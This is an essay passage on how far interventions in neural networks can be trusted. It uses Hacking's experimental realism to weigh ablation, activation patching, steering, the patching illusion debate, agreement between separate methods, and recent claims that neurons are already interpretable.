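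Complete access lets researchers plant a known signal in the very network they are studying, an option microscopists seldom have. They can add a chosen direction to its activations at a chosen strength, on any input, and check whether the instrument detects it. This removes most doubts about whether the signal's surroundings are realistic. The doubt Weber raised about the pulse itself remains, because the planted direction is the kind of feature the researcher already has in mind, and the network may represent things in some other way.

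## Changing the activations and watching the output

Researchers can test an instrument by adding a known direction to a network's activations, but they more often change activations to test a claim about the network itself. If a feature represents dogs, removing it should change how the network processes a sentence about dogs, and adding it should make the network mention dogs in a text that has none. Hacking relied on this warrant from intervention more than on any other.

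### Needles and electron guns

Hacking's example of injecting fluid into a cell comes from a passage of *Microscopes* headed "Don't just peer: interfere". The microscopist makes the glass needle by hand and drives it with a plunger large enough to see and hold. The microscopist turns the screw and, at the same moment, sees fluid ooze from the tip in the image, so the hand's movement is independent evidence of what is happening in the specimen. Hacking compares the microscopist to a scuba diver, who learns to see underwater only by swimming around.

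Hacking's other example is the electron, which nobody can see through a microscope. Physicists spray electrons from a gun, using them as a tool to study weak neutral currents. Hacking's slogan was "if you can spray them, then they are real". Resnik (1994) explains in *Hacking's Experimental Realism* that Hacking did not want this case for realism to depend on the truth of any theory, or on inferring whatever best explains the evidence. To use electrons this way, physicists need only a few "home truths" about them, such as their mass, charge and spin. Hacking was less confident about black holes, which nobody can use as a tool.

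Hacking's argument is harder to state. Miller considers five readings of it in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?* On one, physicists' success with electrons would be a miracle if electrons didn't exist. That is an inference from success to its best explanation, so it won't persuade anyone who distrusts such inferences, and Hacking denied making it. He said that physicists rely on electrons when they design the gun, rather than building it and then inferring that electrons exist.

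On another reading, physicists who use electrons cannot help treating them as real, but this may only be a fact about physicists. Hacking considered whether good experimenters tend to treat whatever they think about as real, and he replied that they believe only in the entities they use. Miller answers that the tendency might be limited to the things they use as tools.

A further objection is that successfully manipulating something is better evidence that a cause exists than that anyone has described it correctly. Around 1800, people could reliably move heat from one body to another, and many of them thought they were moving a weightless fluid called caloric. Something did pass between the bodies, but it was not a fluid.

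### Three ways to change an activation

Suppose a layer's activation vector on some input is *h* = (2, 1), and a researcher thinks the unit-length direction *d* = (0.6, 0.8) represents dogs. The reading along *d* is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The researcher can change this reading in three ways and then run the rest of the network from the new vector.

- Removal, or ablation, sets the reading to zero by subtracting 2 of *d*, which leaves (0.8, −0.6). Some researchers set the reading to its average over many inputs instead, because zero may be a value that never occurs.
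- Patching copies the reading from another run. If the reading on the other input was 5, the researcher adds 3 of *d* and gets (3.8, 3.4). In general the new vector is *h* + (*p*′ − *p*)*d*, where *p* is the old reading and *p*′ the copied one.
- Steering adds a chosen amount of *d*, whatever the reading was. Adding 10 of it gives (8, 9).

Researchers also patch whole components. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher records one component's activations on that sentence, then inserts them while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

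### Sensitivity is not use

Nobody can spray a particle that does not exist. If there were no electrons, an electron gun would emit something else or nothing, and experiments that relied on the electron's charge and mass would go wrong. But any list of numbers of the right length is a vector, and a program will add it to an activation whether or not the network ever uses it. Being able to add a vector is therefore no evidence that the network uses it, and that evidence has to come from what the network does after the vector is added.

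Makelov and colleagues devised a tiny network that shows how little an effect on the output may reveal about how a network normally works. It takes one number *x* and computes three activations, (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second activation plus the third, so it always equals *x*. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is 0 on every input. If a researcher adds 1 to the second unit, the output rises by 2, a large and repeatable effect. But a researcher who concluded that the second unit carries the signal would be wrong, because it contributes nothing to the output unless someone changes it.

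If a drug changes a patient's mood, some cells in the brain respond to it, but that doesn't mean a healthy brain contains the drug. Likewise, successful steering shows that later layers are sensitive to a change in the steered direction, but it may show nothing else.

Hacking's needle also served a different purpose. It showed that the image was connected to the specimen, and nobody doubts that connection for a network. Researchers intervene on a network to settle whether it uses a certain part, and whether it uses that part for the purpose the label describes.

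A probe can find information in activations that the rest of the network ignores, as with the random copies of BERT. Changing the activations can help detect this. If a researcher steers along the direction the probe found and the output doesn't change at any strength, it is doubtful that the network uses that direction on those inputs. In the tiny network, this test correctly rules out the first unit.

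### Removing one cause of two

Failing to change the output by removing a unit is weaker evidence that the unit doesn't matter than failing to change it by steering. Suppose two units have activations *a* and *b*, the output is max(*a*, *b*), and both activations are 1 on some input. Removing only *a* gives max(0, 1) = 1, and removing only *b* gives max(1, 0) = 1. A researcher who removes one unit at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters, even though the output depends only on these two units and falls to 0 when both are removed.

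Philosophers call it overdetermination when several causes are present and each is enough by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as the main weakness of causal methods in the field, since large networks contain many redundant pathways. A second cause can also appear only after the first is removed. Researchers who remove a component sometimes find that later components, normally inactive, make up for it, which they call the hydra effect. The removed component may then have been the only cause on the ordinary run, even though removing it shows no effect.

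Patching can do better on the max example, depending on the value in the other run. Copying *a* = 3 from that run makes the output 3, which shows that *a* can matter, but copying *a* = 0 leaves the output unchanged.

Researchers can look for redundant pathways by removing units in combination, but a layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion triples, so nobody will try them all in a large network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that redundancy may also depend on the context, in which case researchers don't know beforehand which interventions would separate the pathways.

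Removing part of a network can also make that part seem to process the input when it doesn't. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 on every input, and the next layer adjusted to that value during training. Setting the unit to zero may badly degrade the output, even though the unit carries no information about the input.

### The patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching along a single direction can mislead, even though patching seems safer than steering because the copied value occurred in some run. In their tiny network, for example, we can copy from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0).

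On input 1 the activations are (1, 0, 1), and on input 5 they are (5, 0, 5). The readings along the direction are 0.71 and 3.54. Patching the second reading into the run on input 1 adds 2.83 times the direction, or (2, 2, 0), so the activations become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as expected if the direction stored the input. But the direction combines a unit that tracks the input and has no effect on the output with a unit that affects the output and never varies. The patch uses the variation in the first unit to set the second, through a pathway that does nothing on any ordinary run.

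To see whether this happens in a real network, Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on unfinished sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, such as "Anna and Tom sat down to eat, and Tom passed the salt to". The model nearly always gives the higher score to the name that appears only once, here "Anna", and the right name's score exceeds the wrong name's by about 3.5 on average. Earlier research had found that certain attention heads, components that move information between words, signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name.

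A layer of 3,072 units lies between the two groups of heads and, according to the earlier work, contributes little. The program condenses its activations into 768 numbers before anything else uses them, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues searched this layer with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output in a chosen way when patched. They copied readings between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, and measured how much of the right name's lead each patch removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name was ahead on average.

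| Activations copied from the other sentence | Share of the lead removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |

Copying the whole layer's activations slightly increased the right name's lead, while copying only one direction removed nearly half of it. Most of that reduction disappeared when the copy left out the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. The same search also found a direction in the main vector passed between layers. Copying that direction removed 140.7% of the lead, and 127.5% when the corresponding part was left out. The search results alone did not show which direction was which.

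Patches of this kind are also closely related to small edits of a network's weights. Makelov and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier researchers could change a model's answer about a fact by editing layers where the fact did not seem to be stored.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They said that these are discoveries about how networks represent things, and that "illusion" is the wrong word. They also argued that the test for an illusion classifies good directions as illusory. In the tiny network, everyone agrees that the third unit, (0, 0, 1), carries the signal. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from input 5 into input 1 along this direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

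The figure of 1.8 holds only if the remainder is not rescaled to length 1. With rescaling, the patch gives the full 5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their case, but here it removes the discrepancy. The test still fails, because the misleading direction then also gives 5. The output is a single number, so only one direction can affect it, and every direction with a connected part reduces to that one. This network is therefore too small for judging the test.

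Their broader point is more convincing. The activations that real inputs produce also vary in disconnected directions, so a good direction may include some of that variation. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the patch flips only 4.2% of answers, whereas they saw matches of around 85% in another study. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually share a signal, and that three with an effect this size would be enough to change the answer.

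The two groups mostly disagree about what a patch is supposed to establish. In the tiny network, the state (3, 2, 1) leads to an output of 5, which might be useful to someone who wants to control the network. But no input ever produces that state, so someone who wants to know how the network computes its output on real inputs learns nothing from this result.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

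Researchers also use patching to test whether a network implements a whole algorithm, as with the XOR networks. In both the algorithm and the network, they copy the same intermediate value (for instance, which of two names was repeated) from a run on one input into a run on another. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two outputs still match. Because the value may not lie in particular neurons, researchers first apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to the activations, then copy some of the resulting coordinates and reverse the function. Patching along a direction is the case where the map is a rotation and the researcher copies one coordinate.

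The definition doesn't require the map to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm that gives the right answers matches any network that also gives them. The proof assumes that different inputs always lead to different activations, that every output has some activation that would produce it, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that all the inputs could in principle be listed.

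The activations identify the input completely, so a flexible enough map can compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap and supply an activation that leads to that answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only converts the chosen activation into an output.

The proof covers only networks that can do the task, but the experiments also included networks that cannot. Sutter and colleagues used the task with two names and tested Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million weights, the two smallest of which never learn the task. With a flexible map, versions of the models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy at every size. This is a more serious failure than a label that scores well on a random network, because causal tests were supposed to catch what labels miss.

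With rotations, the accuracy of the 410-million-weight model came close to 100% only after full training, and it rose with the model's ability to do the task. But using only rotations assumes that networks store the relevant values along straight directions, which is part of what the researchers wanted to find out. Sutter and colleagues say they share the intuition that rotations reveal something true but cannot justify it formally.

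The assumption has some support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores such a value non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because researchers mostly search with linear methods.

Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine an English model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves as before. Suppose this neuron's activation is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", while the activation along another direction, which the model uses, is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. The two activations are then (−2,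 −1) for "the man" and (2, −1) for "the woman".

Patching from "the woman" into "the man" along the diagonal between the two axes changes the vector to (0, 1), and the model then writes "are" after "the man next to the counter". This makes it look as though gender controls whether the verb is plural.

Unlike the second unit in the tiny network, the number direction here is in constant use, and the patch gives it exactly the value it has for an ordinary plural. An unmodified run would expose the mistake, because the model writes "is" after "the woman". The mistake is harder to catch when the supposed rule and the real one agree on every ordinary input. The same paper reports parasite features in experiments on syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related formal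 point that even exact agreement under intervention does not determine where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented.

### What could restore the warrant

A researcher who finds a direction by searching for one that changes the output in a certain way learns very little from that change. The researcher learns more if the direction also has an effect that they predicted but did not search for. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues ran a modest version of this test by training the flexible maps on sentences with some names and testing them on sentences with other names. The maps failed, although they had worked on new sentences with familiar names.

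Makelov and colleagues give a stronger example. They knew from the earlier account of GPT-2 which heads copy the name, so they calculated the direction that would most shift those heads' attention from one name to the other, without fitting it to the model's answers. Patching along this direction removed 111.5% of the right name's lead, and 106.5% when they left out the disconnected part.

Pharmacologists test whether a larger dose has a larger effect, and researchers can vary the strength of a patch or a steering vector in the same way. A graded response helps to rule out mere damage, since an activation far outside its normal range may change the output erratically. It does not rule out the patching illusion. In the tiny network, the response is perfectly graded, with copying from input 5 giving 5 and copying from input 9 giving 9. Researchers also need to test both directions, because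 in the max example raising *a* above 1 raises the output but lowering it has no effect.

Complete access helps most with finding side effects. A biologist who injects a cell can't list everything that changed, but a researcher can run thousands of unrelated texts through a model with and without an intervention and compare every output. Missing effects are also evidence. If an edit changed where a model places the Eiffel Tower, the model's answers about the tower's neighbourhood should change too, and Makelov and colleagues cite studies in which edits to single facts often failed to carry over to related ones. A test for side effects still needs a baseline, because autoencoders with barely trained directions matched fully trained ones on Korznikov and colleagues' editing test. The parasite feature might not pass a good test, however. In a real model, gender also affects pronouns, so a patch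 that changes "is" to "are" could well disturb a later "he" or "she".

Finally, a researcher can check that an intervention keeps the activations within their usual range. This catches the patch in the tiny network, which sets the second unit to 2 when it is normally always 0. Makelov and colleagues likewise found that their patch in GPT-2 pushed the layer's output to values it doesn't normally take. The parasite patch passes if the researcher checks only the number direction. Catching it requires noticing that the gender neuron is never normally 0, and with thousands of dimensions there are far too many combinations to check each one.

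Copying a whole layer's activations at the last word of a sentence avoids the problem, because the network was in that state on the other input. But the copy includes everything the layer held there, so a researcher can't tell which part mattered. Copying a smaller part makes it more likely that the result is a state the network has never been in.

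## Agreement between different methods

The results of an intervention can fit more than one description of a network, and a natural next step is to analyse the network again with a different method. Hacking's main example of using a second method in *Microscopes* comes from his first experience in a laboratory. A low-powered electron microscope shows small dots inside blood platelets. Biologists call them dense bodies, which means only that they stop enough electrons to appear without any stain. Biologists guessed from the dots' behaviour in developing and diseased cells that they had some role in the blood, but the microscope might have been producing them.

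Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that it was. He mounted slices of platelets on a lettered metal grid and photographed them with an electron microscope. Then he stained the same slices and photographed them with a fluorescence microscope, which forms its image from light the stain gives off. He used the letters to match each square of a slice across the two pictures. The dots were in the same places, and within five minutes of examining the pictures Skaer knew he had been wrong.

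Hacking calls this reasoning an argument from coincidence. The transmission of electrons and the emission of fluorescent light have almost no physics in common. If the dots were artefacts, two unrelated processes would have repeatedly produced the same arrangement by accident, which Hacking thinks would be "a preposterous coincidence". The argument doesn't depend on knowing what the dots are. The Cell Image Library, a collection of micrographs, describes them as granules containing serotonin and calcium, among other things, and the calcium makes them opaque to electrons.

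In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Franklin says the argument is strong because different instruments have different backgrounds and systematic errors. He concedes that we need a theory of light to say that two microscopes are different, but thinks the argument holds anyway. The argument is weaker, though, when the instruments are similar. Franklin counts Voyager 2's detection of electric discharges in Saturn's rings as independent confirmation of Voyager 1's. The second detection rules out a fault peculiar to Voyager 1, but the two spacecraft had nearly the same design, so it could not rule out a flaw in that design.

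Even Skaer's two pictures came from the same slices, so damage from slicing could have appeared in both. Microscopists in several laboratories came to agree on mesosomes because they shared a method of preparation. Hacking claims only that the dots are not artefacts of the electron microscope. A micrograph in the Cell Image Library helps rule out damage from slicing, since it shows dense granules in a whole platelet that nobody had sliced or fixed.

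### Two readings of one activation

Two programs that copy the same activation from the same run will both report 2 if the unit passed on 2. If one reports 3, it has a bug. Their agreement is worth checking once to confirm that the programs work, but further copies add nothing, just as a hundred prints of one electron micrograph would not have helped Skaer. He was uncertain about the step from the platelet to the picture, and a second instrument tested that step. In a network, the uncertain steps are splitting the activations and interpreting the parts, so only agreement between decompositions or between interpretations can be evidence.

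Comparing decompositions is harder than comparing micrographs because no lettered grid shows which features in two lists correspond. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists several ways to compare the features of sparse autoencoders (SAE latents): by their directions, the inputs that activate them, their effects on the output, and their descriptions in words. These comparisons can give different answers. For example, two features might both be labeled "French" although one is inactive on French questions.

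Once researchers have matched the features, they have to ask what the two methods had in common. Often it is a great deal:

- The recorded activations. If both methods learn from the same recordings, neither can find a feature that those texts never activate, and both may pick out directions that stand out only in that sample.
- The test texts. If a word appears mostly in legal documents in the collection that researchers use for labelling, both features may get the label "legal language" when they respond only to the word.
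- The assumption that features are directions. Barez and colleagues count this among the field's core hypotheses. If a network stores some quantity along a curve, every method that looks for straight directions will misdescribe it, possibly in the same way.
- The labelling model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to describe both neurons and features and to predict their activity from the descriptions. Using one judge is sensible for finding out which are easier to describe. But if the judge tends to notice topics and overlook grammar, its labels will agree for that reason.

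Two autoencoders that differ only in their random seed share everything on this list. A feature found in both is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights, but it could still be an artefact of something they share.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose that each of *k* methods has a chance *e* of reporting a particular artefact through some failure of its own. Suppose there is also a chance *s* of a shared failure that makes all of them report it. If the shared failure happens, they agree. If it doesn't, which has probability 1 − *s*, they agree on the artefact only if each fails separately, which has probability *e*ᵏ. So the chance that all *k* methods agree on the artefact is

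*s* + (1 − *s*)*e*ᵏ

With *e* = 0.1, this gives:

| Number of methods | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.01 | *s* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

Without shared failures, each new method makes agreement on an artefact ten times less likely. With a 5% chance that all the methods fail together (*s* = 0.05), a third method lowers the chance of such agreement only from 0.060 to 0.051, and no number of further methods can bring it below 0.05. Two methods that share no failures have only a 0.01 chance of agreeing on an artefact.

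A researcher mostly wants to know how many of the agreed parts are artefacts. Suppose half of the candidate parts are real, and each method independently finds a real part 80% of the time. All three methods then find about 51% of the real parts. Of all the parts that the three methods agree on, about one in 500 is an artefact if *s* = 0, and about one in 11 if *s* = 0.05.

These values are only illustrations, and nobody knows the true ones for interpretability methods. Running all the methods on a network with random weights would give a rough estimate of part of *s*, because anything they agree on there can't be something the network learned.

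In Skaer's experiment, *e* was tiny because a whole arrangement of dots is unlikely to match by accident, and *s* was tiny because the methods relied on unrelated physics. Researchers can also make *e* small for features by requiring directions to match closely, but this does nothing to reduce *s*. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) separates the question of whether different methods converge from whether any of them finds the true factors, and suggests that the first is easier to answer.

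### Neurons and transcoder features in the same network

In a comparison within a single model, *ICA Lens* (2026) matches each direction found by independent component analysis (ICA) with the nearest direction in a public sparse autoencoder for the same layer. ICA is an older statistical method that looks for directions whose readings are independent of one another. The typical overlap was moderate, and many ICA directions had no close partner. Pairs with high overlap often activated on the same token. ICA and autoencoders have different goals, but both look for directions in activations. In practice, ICA also favours readings that are mostly near zero and occasionally large, much as a sparsity penalty does.

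Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured the overlap between learned features and a model's own neurons. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Each feature has an encoder direction for reading the input and a decoder direction for writing the output, and a neuron has a similar pair in its incoming and outgoing weights. Neurons in these models can have positive or negative activations, and they treated the two cases as separate units. They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if both of its directions had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the transcoder, with the corresponding directions of a single neuron.

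They examined 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion weights. Neuron features were rare in early layers but typically accounted for more than half of all feature activity in late layers. In the late layers of Google's Gemma models, they made up 6% of the dictionary in the smallest model and 37% in the largest, and 58% to 83% of the activity. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of different sizes for one layer of Gemma 3 4B and measured the share of neurons that had at least one matching feature. It was 78% with 32,000 features and 93% with 256,000.

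This agreement is unlikely to be luck. A transcoder's loss doesn't refer to neurons, but each transcoder feature has much the same form as a neuron, so copying a neuron is an easy way to lower the loss. The amount of overlap also depends partly on how researchers set up the training, and the starting weights matter a lot. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder directions at the neurons' directions instead of at random, the share of features with an encoder cosine above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss. In most of the transcoders they trained from random starts at this layer, neuron features accounted for only 13 to 25% of the activity.

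Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the transcoder with the layer without using labels or matching rules. They used the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in a layer's output would change if each number in its input changed slightly. It can be calculated from the weights for any input. They compared the two Jacobians with a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did its neuron features alone, and the remaining features scored about 0.05. A feature that copies a neuron's weights also copies its contribution to the Jacobian, so the higher score for neuron features is not very informative. The low score for the others is more informative, because it suggests that they help to rebuild the output without responding to small changes as the layer does.

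An intervention supports some of the units that different methods agree on. Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons, and removing the features' contributions lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

The methods also disagree in places. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron almost never was. The transcoder may have recovered phrases that the network spreads over many neurons, or it may use phrase features only because they reduce its error. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features. Hacking notes that dense bodies don't show up under every technique either. A single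 neuron could not reveal a phrase that the network stores across many of them, so the neurons' failure to detect these phrases is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent them.

### Starting from the weights

Decomposing a model's weights, rather than its recorded activations, looks like a good source of independent evidence. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix in a small language model into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. The training procedure favours decompositions in which the network needs only a few pieces on any one input. It also requires that the other pieces can be switched off, wholly or partly, without much effect on the output, even when a search picks a damaging combination.

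Autoencoders and transcoders both split features into narrower ones as their dictionaries grow, and this method seems to avoid that failure. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to eight times as many pieces, the number the model used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of active transcoder features grew with the dictionary. A match between a piece of the weights and a transcoder feature would therefore be useful. But Bushnaq and colleagues say there is no "straightforward apples-to-apples comparison" between the two kinds of unit. They compared how few units each method needed for a given accuracy, and how easily a language model could spot the odd one out among texts that activate a unit. Two methods can score equally on such tests while splitting the network in different ways.

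Weight methods and activation methods also differ less than their names suggest. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) shows that one can rewrite a transcoder as a decomposition of weights, because each of its features is already a pair of directions, one for reading and one for writing. Bushnaq and colleagues' method learns which pieces matter by running the network on text, so it can miss the same things as any method that uses similar text.

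Weights can also provide a separate check on labels. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) works out what a feature does from its direct connections to the rest of the model, without a text collection or a labelling model, and then removes the feature to test the prediction. If the result matches a label that a language model wrote from example texts, the match can't come from the texts or from the labelling model's tendencies. The match is weaker evidence that the feature was a good way to split the activations, because the autoencoder still learned it from recorded activations.

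*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a method less similar to autoencoders. The researchers sampled many slightly altered versions of the weights of a small model, Pythia-14M. For each token in context, they measured how the model's error on that token varied together with a quantity tied to each attention head, which gave one number per head. Grouping 780,000 tokens by the similarity of these numbers produced 510 clusters, such as variable names that follow a multiplication sign. They found that 259 clusters (50.8%) matched an autoencoder feature, meaning that the feature was unusually active on the cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on tokens from other clusters.

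The autoencoders, however, came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for the smaller one. The overlap therefore can't show that two methods found the same parts of one network. Both models learned from the same text, so both methods may be picking up its patterns. Autoencoders can pick up such patterns even in networks with random weights. This is less of a concern for the clusters because they depend on how well the model predicts each token. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate, partly because each token belongs to only one cluster but can activate several features.

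### New inputs and the history of training

People trust temperature readings partly because thermometers that work by expansion, electrical resistance and infrared radiation agree. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) contrasts these thermometers with instruments that learn from data how to turn observations into a measurement. Two learned instruments can pass the same accuracy tests and still disagree systematically, especially on data unlike their training data. In the paper's case study, models that estimated temperature from sensor data disagreed in this way despite passing the same tests.

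For interpretability, this suggests testing agreement on inputs that neither method used, chosen so that a shared mistake would show. Suppose two methods each find a feature and both features are labeled "contracts". A researcher could run the network on an old poem full of the word "shall" and on a contract in plain English that avoids it. If both features are active on the poem and inactive on the contract, the label is wrong even though the methods agree. If nearly every contract in the original collection contained "shall", testing more passages from it might never have revealed the mistake.

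A network's training history is another source of evidence. Some developers save copies of a network at many points during training, and a decomposition of the finished network doesn't use the earlier copies. If a feature serves to close HTML tags, something like it should appear around the time the network gets better at closing them, and researchers can date that improvement from the outputs alone. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that similar development during training is evidence that circuits in two networks are the same. Its case study found correspondences between attention heads that focus on the previous token, in models that differed only in seed or size.

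Similar timing is weak evidence when many abilities improve gradually together, because almost any feature would seem to appear with almost any skill. A sudden change in both at the same point in training is much harder to explain as coincidence. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on a model with 3 million weights, whose response to particular text patterns was small at first and then grew quickly.

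## What a unit's activity means, and when a reading amounts to understanding

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In 2020, Chris Olah and his collaborators presented it as a clear example of a unit that mixes unrelated concepts, and Bricken and colleagues interpreted it the same way three years later. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, one of the 2020 collaborators, argues instead that the neuron detects a pointed V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both contain.

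The neuron hadn't changed, and neither reading depends on a faulty record. Cammarata had seen hundreds of times the grid of images that activate the neuron, but he says he had never spent a few seconds asking what single thing the images might have in common.

Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a Dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate it. Head Topics also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. The two readings therefore differ less than the headlines suggested.

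### From one neuron to most of them

Cammarata draws a much larger conclusion from cases like this one, in an essay he calls an informal working hypothesis. He thinks the field misread its main evidence for superposition, and that most of what looked like arbitrary mixing was "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it mixed two unrelated things.

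His best evidence against superposition in InceptionV1 concerns its last layer, where he and his colleagues originally found almost no interpretable neurons. He says that after later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, it should have remained, because the improved network has no more neurons and just as much to represent. This is a good argument about that layer, but it may not hold for language models, which have different tasks and architectures.

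GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, has 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata interpreted 1.7% of them in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI. Using current AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

Cammarata's preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a newer model from Alibaba, is that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures appear in long extracts from the essay that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in his newsletter, thezvi.

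A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. In many current language models, each neuron computes two sums from its inputs, a gate and an "up" value. A fixed rule adjusts the gate, pushing negative values close to zero, and the neuron multiplies the result by the up value. For example, the rule turns a gate of 3 into about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7 if the up value is 2 and about −5.7 if it is −2. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of outgoing weights, so the two signs push later layers in opposite directions. It therefore makes sense to interpret the signs separately, and a program can always detect which one occurred.

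### How much the percentages can bear

The 500 neurons are enough for a decent estimate, since a share of 70% in a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points. But 1.7% and 70% don't measure the same thing.

The 2023 project scored labels the older way, by having a language model predict the activation on every token. A neuron counted as interpreted if the predictions followed the real activations closely enough. Head Topics reports that 1.7% was the project's most generous measure. The newer figure, 70%, is the share of neurons with one main meaning. A neuron that responds only to passages about France could still have failed in 2023, because knowing the topic isn't enough to predict whether the activation on a given word will be 2 or 6. We therefore don't know how much of the rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from better tools and how much from an easier criterion.

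The comparison with Qwen3-32B is even looser. Mowshowitz, who thinks the research is a solid contribution, stresses that there was no "apples-to-apples jump" from 1.7% to 90%, because the model changed too. The count also changed, from whole neurons to their positive and negative poles. If a neuron's positive activations always concern France and its negative ones always concern knitting, the neuron has two unrelated meanings, but counting by pole records two successes and no failures.

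Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He called the research interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The definition depends heavily on what counts as "related". Each step from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself" is easy to follow, but enough such steps can connect almost any two things.

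A later paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that the neurons of language models are sparse and that people can write concise descriptions of them that predict their activity. It is not an independent replication, because it is the companion paper to the essay and Cammarata is one of its five authors, all at Goodfire.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), from a different organisation, Anthropic, examined what each neuron contributes to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is broadly consistent with Cammarata's claim but doesn't confirm his percentages, because they counted occasions, whereas he counted neurons or poles. A neuron that contributes unrelated concepts only on different occasions would not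 add to their figure.

Some support came before the essay, when Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. Researchers had turned to autoencoders partly because they expected neurons to do worse. But sparse activity means only that a unit is usually inactive, and a unit that is usually inactive can still respond to several unrelated things.

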